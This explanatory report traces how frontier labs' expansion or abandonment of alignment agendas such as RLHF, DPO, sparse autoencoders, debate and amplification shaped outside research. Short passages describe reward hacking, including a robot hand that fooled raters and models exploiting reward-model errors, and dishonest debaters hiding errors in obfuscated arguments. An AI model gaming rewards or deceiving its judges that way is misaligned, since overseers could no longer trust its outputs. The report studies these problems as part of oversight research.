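# How AI labs' decisions to expand or drop alignment research change the wider field

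## What a lab's change of priorities can tell outsiders and what it can change for them

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. A large part of it happens inside the few companies that train the most capable models, and much of the rest depends on those companies' models, tools and job openings. When one of these companies takes up or drops a line of alignment research, researchers elsewhere have to decide whether to follow. Some change course because they have learned something about the research, and others because the jobs, software or money moved. Researchers who follow salaries rather than evidence about which ideas fail may leave an idea that was working or crowd into one that was not.

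### The basic terms

Most of this research concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and then produces text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages, including pre-training, which gives it a broad base of information, and fine-tuning, which trains it further on more specific data. When the model processes an input, each layer of the network computes intermediate numbers called internal activations. Several of the research agendas in later sections are attempts to read these activations.

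People use the word "alignment" for more than one thing. Scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's models have, so in practice researchers mostly study behavior. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended," which this section adopts. But *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals: a system that reliably carries out the tasks people give it, a system that does not worsen harmful social trends, and a system that does not pursue ends of its own against human interests. These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make up fewer facts makes it more reliable, but someone who worries about AI takeover may object because a more competent model could also be better at evading oversight. A company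 can truthfully say that it increased its alignment work in the same year that it ended the work an outsider would call alignment, so it is safer for outsiders to track individual research agendas than a lab's total effort.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A research agenda is a line of work defined by a shared problem, a favored method and a reason to expect the method to help. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, catalogs agendas in much this way. One of its entries covers sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The stated reason for hope is that researchers could break the activations into basic parts and use those parts to identify deception and other misbehavior.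 Another entry suggests how large a part the labs play in the field. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time staff work "in some sense" on the everyday tuning of model outputs that most labs' post-training teams do.

Reprioritization is a lab's decision to give a research agenda more or fewer people, computing resources or publications, or to end it. But some of what looks from outside like company policy may be a few researchers following their interests. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything," and warns that the company is hard to model as a single agent.

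An outside researcher is someone who works on alignment at a university, nonprofit, government institute or startup rather than at the lab that made the decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on neural networks' internal computations, lists authors from nonprofits such as FAR AI and EleutherAI and universities such as Harvard and MIT, alongside staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A footnote marks some of the work as "done prior to joining Anthropic." Outsiders write papers with lab staff and sometimes become lab staff, and presumably some of them hear a lab's reasons for a decision long before anyone publishes them.

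### The forms a change of priorities takes

Founding a team is the most visible way for a lab to change its priorities. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a group that would work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, spread over four years. It contained a plan and a call for applicants, but no new experiments. OpenAI also addressed people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment, telling them "this is your time to make the switch!"

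A lab can instead publish a negative result and stop. In an informal update in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had performed worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and that the team was putting fundamental SAE research aside "for the moment." Outsiders can see how large this change was only by comparing it with an earlier update, in which the same team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

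A lab can still release tools for a method it no longer prioritizes. After stepping back from SAEs, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of ready-trained SAEs and related networks for its Gemma 3 models, with a demo and a tutorial. Training SAEs has a large up-front cost, so a free set lets students run experiments they could not otherwise afford.

A lab can also dissolve a team or lose the people who led its work, and the two often happen together. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a couple of days after Ilya Sutskever, his co-lead on Superalignment, announced his own departure. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research efforts. But a team can also survive its founders' departure, and a lab can close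 a team while its members continue the same experiments under another manager.

Outsiders have the least to cite when a lab stops publishing alignment research without explaining why, because they have to infer what happened from what is missing. In its entry on OpenAI, for example, Arb Research lists the company's safety teams and then adds, "No named successor to Superalignment."

Outsiders sometimes cannot agree on whether a lab has made a decision. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The next month the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to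 *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams answer for areas such as biological and cyber risk, so the disagreement is over what to call this arrangement.

### Results, decisions and resources

Three things can reach an outsider when a lab changes its priorities: published results, the bare fact of the decision, and changed resources.

An outsider can check published results by rerunning the experiment, looking for a flaw in the setup, or asking whether the results bear on her own problem. If she changes direction because the results or the reasons behind them changed her beliefs about the agenda, that is an evidence-driven shift.

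Outsiders may learn that a lab has started or stopped a research agenda without learning why. Those who copy the move without knowing the reasons are herding, and if enough people copy one another, an information cascade can follow, in which later choices carry no new information. Even without the reasons, the lab's choice is a clue to what its staff saw, which usually includes failed runs and half-finished comparisons that no one wrote up. The strength of the clue depends on how much more likely the choice would be if the agenda were failing than if it were sound, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

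When a lab's priorities change, so can the resources available to outsiders: jobs, computing access, tools, grants and an audience. A researcher can leave an agenda without changing her mind about it, because the lab that hired people like her no longer does or because reviewers have lost interest. Such an opportunity-driven shift need not be cynical, since people have to work where they can get paid and have access to the models.

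Labs do not always deliver the resources they announce. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the Superalignment team never received anything close to its 20%, and one said there had never been clear metrics for calculating that share. Access to a lab's systems can also fall short of what was promised. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI opened a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models and safeguards on site. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, but many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders may well act on a promise alone, so the dates of the promise and its delivery both matter.

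In practice, a lab's results, decisions and resources tend to reach outsiders together. The March 2025 update from Smith and colleagues reported experiments and a decision, and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They also wrote that their own results were "not enough to pivot on their own," and that negative findings from other groups had helped to persuade them. The Google DeepMind team's later *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models toward problems with measurable progress, and called on researchers in industry and academia to join. Nanda (2025) argued for that turn in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, dated December 1, 2025. Someone who dropped SAEs that winter could have been persuaded by the experiments, impressed by the team's standing, or worried about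 finding a job.

### An invented example

Suppose ten people at a frontier lab work on a method for detecting a model's lies from its internal activations. In a test on 1,000 lies, their method detects 600, while a much simpler classifier detects 900 with the same rate of false alarms. A doctoral student elsewhere has spent a year on the same method. She relies on the lab's code and hopes to work at the lab.

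Suppose the lab publishes the test result and keeps working on the method. The student now has the numbers and can rerun the test, and unless she finds a mistake, she should think less of the method. The people who know the method best are staying with it, which weakly suggests they think the flaw is fixable, though they may be continuing only because nobody has reviewed the budget. The code, job openings and readers for her next paper are still there, so if she quits now, the test result is the most likely reason.

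Now suppose the lab publishes the same result and stops working on the method. The evidence from the test is still 600 against 900. But she also learns that ten well-placed people think their time is better spent elsewhere, and they may know of failures they never wrote up. Their judgment is relative, though. The lab might have stopped because another method improved or because a product launch needed staff, and neither would mean that this method had become worse. If the team explains its reasons, she can weigh them. Her prospects have also shrunk, because the lab has no job in her specialty and no one there maintains the code. If she would quit now but would have stayed had the lab continued, the test can't explain the difference, because its result is the same in both cases.

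If the lab stops without publishing, the student still loses the openings and the maintained code, but she gets no numbers. She may find out only months later, when her questions about the code go unanswered. She would expect a silent stop after a result like 600 against 900, but she might also see one if the team's leader had resigned, if the lab had cut the budget, or if the company had built an excellent lie detector and kept it as a trade secret. She has some reason to lower her opinion of the method, but little idea by how much, and no idea which part of it failed. She may well spend half a year building a test that the lab has already run.

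Real cases are rarely this simple, but the same comparison still helps. If a lab published a bad result and kept hiring, lost jobs at that lab do not explain why outsiders left. Unpublished data from a lab that stopped publishing cannot have persuaded outsiders who never heard about it.

### The cases

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, with DeepMind | Researchers train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of behaviors, the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) |
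| 2018 | OpenAI | Researchers propose debate and iterated amplification, two ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | The company founds the Superalignment team |
| 2023 to 2024 | Anthropic | Researchers publish dictionary-learning results obtained with SAEs |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | The leaders of Superalignment leave, and Bloomberg reports that the company has dissolved the team |
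| 2024 to 2026 | Investors and foundations | Funders put money into interpretability |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Smith and colleagues publish negative results on SAEs and step back from fundamental SAE research |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Nanda presents the interpretability team's pragmatic turn |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | The company merges safety and research under one vice president as its head of safety leaves |
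| August 2026 | OpenAI | The Financial Times reports the end of the Preparedness team, and OpenAI denies it |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | The company begins embedded assessments with four outside organizations |

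## From 2017: OpenAI adopts learning from human preferences and universities follow

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Video games come with a score, but it is hard to write a good formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer. A system trained on a crude formula may learn to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward function from people's choices.

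Academics had worked on learning from human preferences for years before the labs took it up. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues credit their basic approach to Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had tried it in 2012 and 2014 on small problems with at most four degrees of freedom. Christiano's group, from OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), made it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

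### How RLHF works

For a chatbot, the developer starts with a pre-trained language model, usually one already fine-tuned on answers that people wrote. The developer then has the model produce two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person will choose answer A over answer B:

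P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Chess ratings work similarly, and the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, in which case training shifts the scores in B's favor. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

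Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has only learned from certain kinds of text, though, and may give high scores to strange text that no person would like. So the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

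adjusted reward(A) = r(A) − β × ln(p_new(A) / p_start(A))

The starting model gave answer A the probability p_start(A), the model in training gives it p_new(A), and β sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose β is 0.5, the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, and training has raised A's probability from 1% to 4% and cut B's from 2% to 1%. A's adjusted reward is 2 − 0.5 × ln(4), or 1.31. B gets a small bonus because it has become less likely, so its adjusted reward is 1 − 0.5 × ln(0.5), or 1.35. The two are now almost equal, so further training toward A would gain nothing, even though the reward model still scores A a full point higher.

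### The lab results, 2017 to 2022

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the real score from the learning system. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 700 choices per robot task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that could see the real score. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 choices per game, the system learned a good deal in most games and beat ordinary reinforcement learning at a racing game, but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game confuse people. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, with 900 choices and less than an hour of their own time.

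*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) put the cost of an Atari run with about 5,000 human choices at roughly $36 for labor, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing. A university could easily have paid that in 2017. The next lab paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added demonstrations by human experts, because an untrained system's random play gives people too little variety to compare.

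At OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). With 5,000 comparisons, the researchers trained the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarization used 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues released code, a smaller model and some of the labels.

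A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their labelers much more closely, with detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time over the ones the original posters had written. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. Some of the RLHF models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, and controlling for length cut their preference rate by about five percentage points.

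Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effects of optimizing too strongly for the reward model's score. As they loosened the drift penalty, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. The group published its comparisons, but few outsiders could have repeated the training, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

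In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to requests from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. The resulting models, InstructGPT, made RLHF standard. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where every fact should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT's output contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

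The main test was somewhat biased toward InstructGPT, because the raters were the same contractors who had supplied the training data and the prompts suited instruction-following models. But contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate, and it also won on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The RLHF run for the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, most of them on OpenAI's alignment team, concluded that for their customers' tasks, more alignment work on existing models was a better investment than training larger models. They also called RLHF a building block for methods such as debate and amplification, which OpenAI researchers had proposed in 2018.

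In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained in much the same way. In July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues) described RLHF as a key part of training GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

### Open models, public data and a cheaper method

A university group that wanted to repeat InstructGPT in early 2022 had no access to GPT-3's weights, OpenAI's customer prompts or a staff of trained labelers. A year later it could download substitutes for most of these. The Stanford paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-2 and two models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, GPT-J and Pythia. Its training data included OpenAI's summary comparisons and 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had published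 with preference labels, so the training needed no new human labels. An open-source RLHF library provided the baseline, and GPT-4 did most of the judging.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model, using a fact that the example above already hints at. When the language model has struck the best balance between reward and drift, every answer to a given prompt has the same adjusted reward. Call that shared value c. Rearranging the penalty formula then gives:

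r(A) = β × ln(p_new(A) / p_start(A)) + c

The value c depends on every possible answer to the prompt, so it is expensive even to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry formula only uses the gap between two scores, and c cancels out. What remains is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

gap = β × ln(p_new(A) / p_start(A)) − β × ln(p_new(B) / p_start(B))

Every term in the gap comes from the language model and a frozen copy of its starting point, so DPO can train the language model directly to make this formula give high probability to the choices people made. If the person chose answer A, the loss is −ln P(A over B), the same loss that would otherwise train the reward model. In the example, A became four times as likely and B half as likely, so the gap is 0.5 × ln(8), or 1.04. This is almost the same as the reward model's ratings, which put A one point above B. The change in the language model's probabilities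 already contains the reward, which is why the paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

RLHF with PPO usually involves four networks: the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model, and another that estimates how much reward to expect. The model also has to generate fresh text throughout training. DPO needs only the first two networks and a fixed set of comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. DPO probably made it possible for university groups with a few GPUs and no labeling budget to run experiments on preference learning.

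The evidence that DPO worked as well as RLHF was good but narrow. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, while PPO's did so 57% of the time. People comparing the two directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. But the largest model had only 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the public PPO model the researchers tried did no better than an untuned model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO.

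### What critics found and what labs did

Casper and colleagues, most of them at universities, listed 23 problems with RLHF. They considered 13 tractable, meaning that better versions of RLHF could fix them. They considered the other 10 fundamental, because a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

Some of the tractable problems come from what raters can see. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from a flat image, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of toward the object it was supposed to grasp. The fundamental problems include the limits of human judgment. In a study of summaries, evaluators with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors. Another fundamental problem is that a single reward model cannot represent people who disagree. Agreement rates in the main lab studies ranged from 63% to 77%.

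Comparisons can also hide how much better one option is. Suppose raters always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. A wins most of the comparisons, even though B's average value is 4 and A's is 1.

Casper and colleagues wrote that research and product teams already knew about many of these flaws, and several of the labs' remedies are older than the list. The drift penalty limits how far a model can exploit errors in the reward model. OpenAI supervised labelers more closely in response to Ziegler's smart copiers. When RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pre-training back in and recovered most of the loss. Anthropic relied less on human raters with "constitutional AI" (2022), in which a language model judges answers against written principles.

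These remedies mostly help with the tractable problems. An AI rater is cheaper than a human one and doesn't get tired, but training still optimizes a learned approximation of what people want, and a capable model can exploit the approximation's errors.

### When the papers came

Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a partial yearly count in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*. They searched preprints' full text for terms such as "preference learning," "RLHF" and "DPO," and kept the preprints that also mentioned audio, music or acoustics.

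| Year | Preprints found | Lab results, products and open models |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | not counted | RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots |
| 2019 | not counted | RLHF on GPT-2, with public code |
| 2020 | 19 | RLHF on summaries, with public comparisons |
| 2021 | 27 | GPT-J, an open model |
| 2022 | 37 | InstructGPT (March), Anthropic's public dialogues (April), ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | 337 | Pythia (April), DPO (May), Llama 2-Chat (July) |
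| 2024 | 926 | |
| 2025, to March 19 | 291 | |

The yearly count of papers rose ninefold in 2023. It had barely changed after OpenAI published convincing results on summaries, along with the data, in 2020. InstructGPT had no clear effect on the count either, though papers take months to write and it may have prompted some of those published in 2023. ChatGPT, Pythia, DPO and Llama 2-Chat all came out within about eight months, so yearly totals cannot separate their effects.

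The numbers also overstate how much research people did. A full-text search catches papers that mention RLHF only in passing, as many did once ChatGPT was famous, and matches for "DPO" from before May 2023 can hardly refer to the method, which was new that month. Broukhim and colleagues screened about 500 candidate papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Researchers were also working in the field before the boom. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a review of work on language, covers 22 papers on training with feedback from before large language models and 50 from after.

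Broader counts are consistent with this pattern but are weaker evidence about RLHF itself. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that the number of reinforcement learning papers of all kinds at five AI conferences grew from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, with faster growth in the last two years. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from the universities it covers and 255 from the companies between January 2020 and March 2025. These papers made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI research (20%) than of the universities' (14%).

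The labs also wrote some of the field's most widely cited papers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts its study of the field from four "canonical" papers with more than 1,000 citations each: Christiano's, Ouyang's and two from Anthropic.

### From preferences to rewards that a program can check

By 2025 attention had moved again, to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program can often check a mathematics answer or a piece of code, so the developer needs neither raters nor a reward model. Many researchers combine this approach with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

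Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, tracked the shift among papers upvoted by Hugging Face users. In mid-2024, about 25% of the reinforcement learning papers mentioned RLHF. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, and both RLHF and DPO were in decline. Du and colleagues are probably right to read this as a pivot from preferences to verifiable rewards, but GRPO can also train on a learned reward model, so its share overstates the move away from human judgment. Their sample also covers only the 2 to 3% of preprints that attract votes, so it measures what people were excited about better than what they were working on. Still, the turnover can be very quick, as in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026), which draws on 8 papers from 2024 and 109 from 2025.

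Checkable rewards do not help much with tone, tact or advice, where no program can check whether an answer is good. They also do not resolve disagreement among raters, a problem statisticians have since taken up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, cites new work on preference learning in *Operations Research* and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, including a 2026 paper on learning from people whose preferences differ.

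## From 2018: debate and iterated amplification lose their first home

RLHF only works where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. People can compare two summaries of a short post, but not easily two long proofs or two analyses in a field they never studied. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that are hard for people to judge. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed two such methods, debate and iterated amplification. Within three years the main people behind them had left the company, and most later work on debate happened elsewhere.

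### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game for two AI debaters and a human judge. Both debaters see a question, state an answer and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The developer trains the debaters by having them play many such games, after which a user can ask for an answer without a debate. OpenAI announced the work on May 3, 2018, under the same title, and included a web interface where people could try the game.

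In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Two debaters answer: Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge doesn't have to weigh beaches, prices and weather, because the debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. The method depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test.

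Their theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Replace the human judge with a program H that has to work in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a single AI hands it solutions to check, it can also settle problems in NP, such as large sudokus, where checking a solution is easy even if finding one is hard. With two debaters, Alice wins on question q if

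there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Here x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every." If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a judge watching perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

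Counting primes shows how a weak judge manages this. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The rules make her split the count, so she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the upper half contains only two, so he challenges it. Alice then claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second range. She splits that into one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges 15–16, and Alice has to name a prime there, so she picks 15. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and that 15 is divisible by 3. For the numbers up to 2^100, which no one could check one by one, a hundred splits would be enough.

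Bob could do this only because he knew every count. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy because they did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, while lying is possible in most real arguments.

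### How iterated amplification works

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification the same year. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as building a training signal for a hard question from the answers to easier subquestions. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, explained the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a bigger task and hands parts of it to copies of that model. A second model learns to imitate the whole team, copies of it become the person's new helpers, and the cycle repeats.

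Suppose the person works for one hour on any question and can split it into four parts. With four copies of a model that imitates an hour of her work, she can put five hours into a question. With four copies of a model that imitates that team, she can put in 21. If W is the number of hours behind the current model, the next team's total is

W_next = 1 + 4 × W

After ten rounds it comes to about 1.4 million hours, although the person never spent more than one hour on anything. That assumes the models imitate perfectly and every question can be split into parts that a person can handle in an hour. In practice, each model's mistakes would pass into the next, and some questions may not split that way.

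### OpenAI's debates between people

Language models in 2018 were far too weak to argue in English, so OpenAI used people in their place. A team named Reflection did this work, and *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) showed the team on a chart of the company's structure in April 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) described the experiments from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. A typical question was whether the water level in a glass rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

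Free-form debates were far from reliable, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from their weak points. The team then made debaters break their arguments into separate claims and choose one to debate. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting vague wording and claiming to have meant whatever was convenient at that moment.

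The team's answer to this was cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of her opponent from earlier in the debate, who did not know which claim the dispute had moved to. An opponent who had not settled on one meaning would probably contradict himself. With human debaters, the team could only approximate this, for example by using teams of two. In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, and Barnes and colleagues thought it helped in practice too. Their next problem was arguments too big for either debater to understand.

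### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a problem they could not solve. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater then knows the conclusion is wrong but has no specific step to attack.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. A standard test proves that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime, picks some number X, and makes two separate claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater who could always say which would be able to find the factors, and such cryptography relies on that being difficult. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. They had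 more trouble with physics, where they built obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that it is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats this many times. If her answer is wrong, many of the claims that help her case will be false, and she won't know which ones either.

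Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and three of them are wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 97% chance of finding no errors. An argument of the same length with no errors would look almost the same to her. In both cases, one debater says every step is correct, and the other says there must be an error but can't point to it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can confirm an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. They believed no such argument exists for many important decisions. They expected the same problem to limit amplification, which also relies on breaking a conclusion into steps that people can judge. One alternative they were considering was to find ways to trust what a model has learned from data. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would suit that work better than more experiments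 with people.

### Who left, and what OpenAI did next

Irving was a main researcher on the 2019 experiments, but the 2020 update credits him only with feedback, so he had probably left OpenAI in between. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recounts that he went on to lead the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind and later joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Dario Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Christiano left at the end of January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where he at first did theoretical research on his own. With his departure, all three people who wrote the debate paper had left OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread about the departures, one commenter wondered what alignment research remained at the company, and another replied that Jan Leike had recently joined to lead it.

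Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026 in a board role, not as a researcher. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined only the nonprofit's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced that it was ending its work on debate or amplification. The negative result and the departures came so close together that an outsider could hardly have told which stopped the experiments.

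Parts of both ideas survived at the company. In 2021 its researchers used a method close to amplification to train a model to summarize whole books. The model summarized passages, then summarized the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. Later projects kept debate's critic but not its two-sided contest in front of a human judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews several of them. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own output was also harder to criticize. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT helped people notice flaws in computer code, though it sometimes made up problems. Prover–verifier games, also from 2024, trained a strong model to write solutions that a small model could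 check. The aim was to make the strong model's reasoning easier to follow, which also helps a judge.

### Experiments at universities and other labs

In July 2022, Irving answered a question about what had happened to debate with "I'm still doing that stuff" (AXRP, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, 2022). Sam Bowman and his collaborators had also taken up debate. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman called debate between AIs with a human moderator the main agenda they were pursuing and traced it to the 2018 paper. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* built on an agenda from New York University (NYU) and Anthropic and thanked both Irving and Leike, so researchers were still exchanging ideas across the companies.

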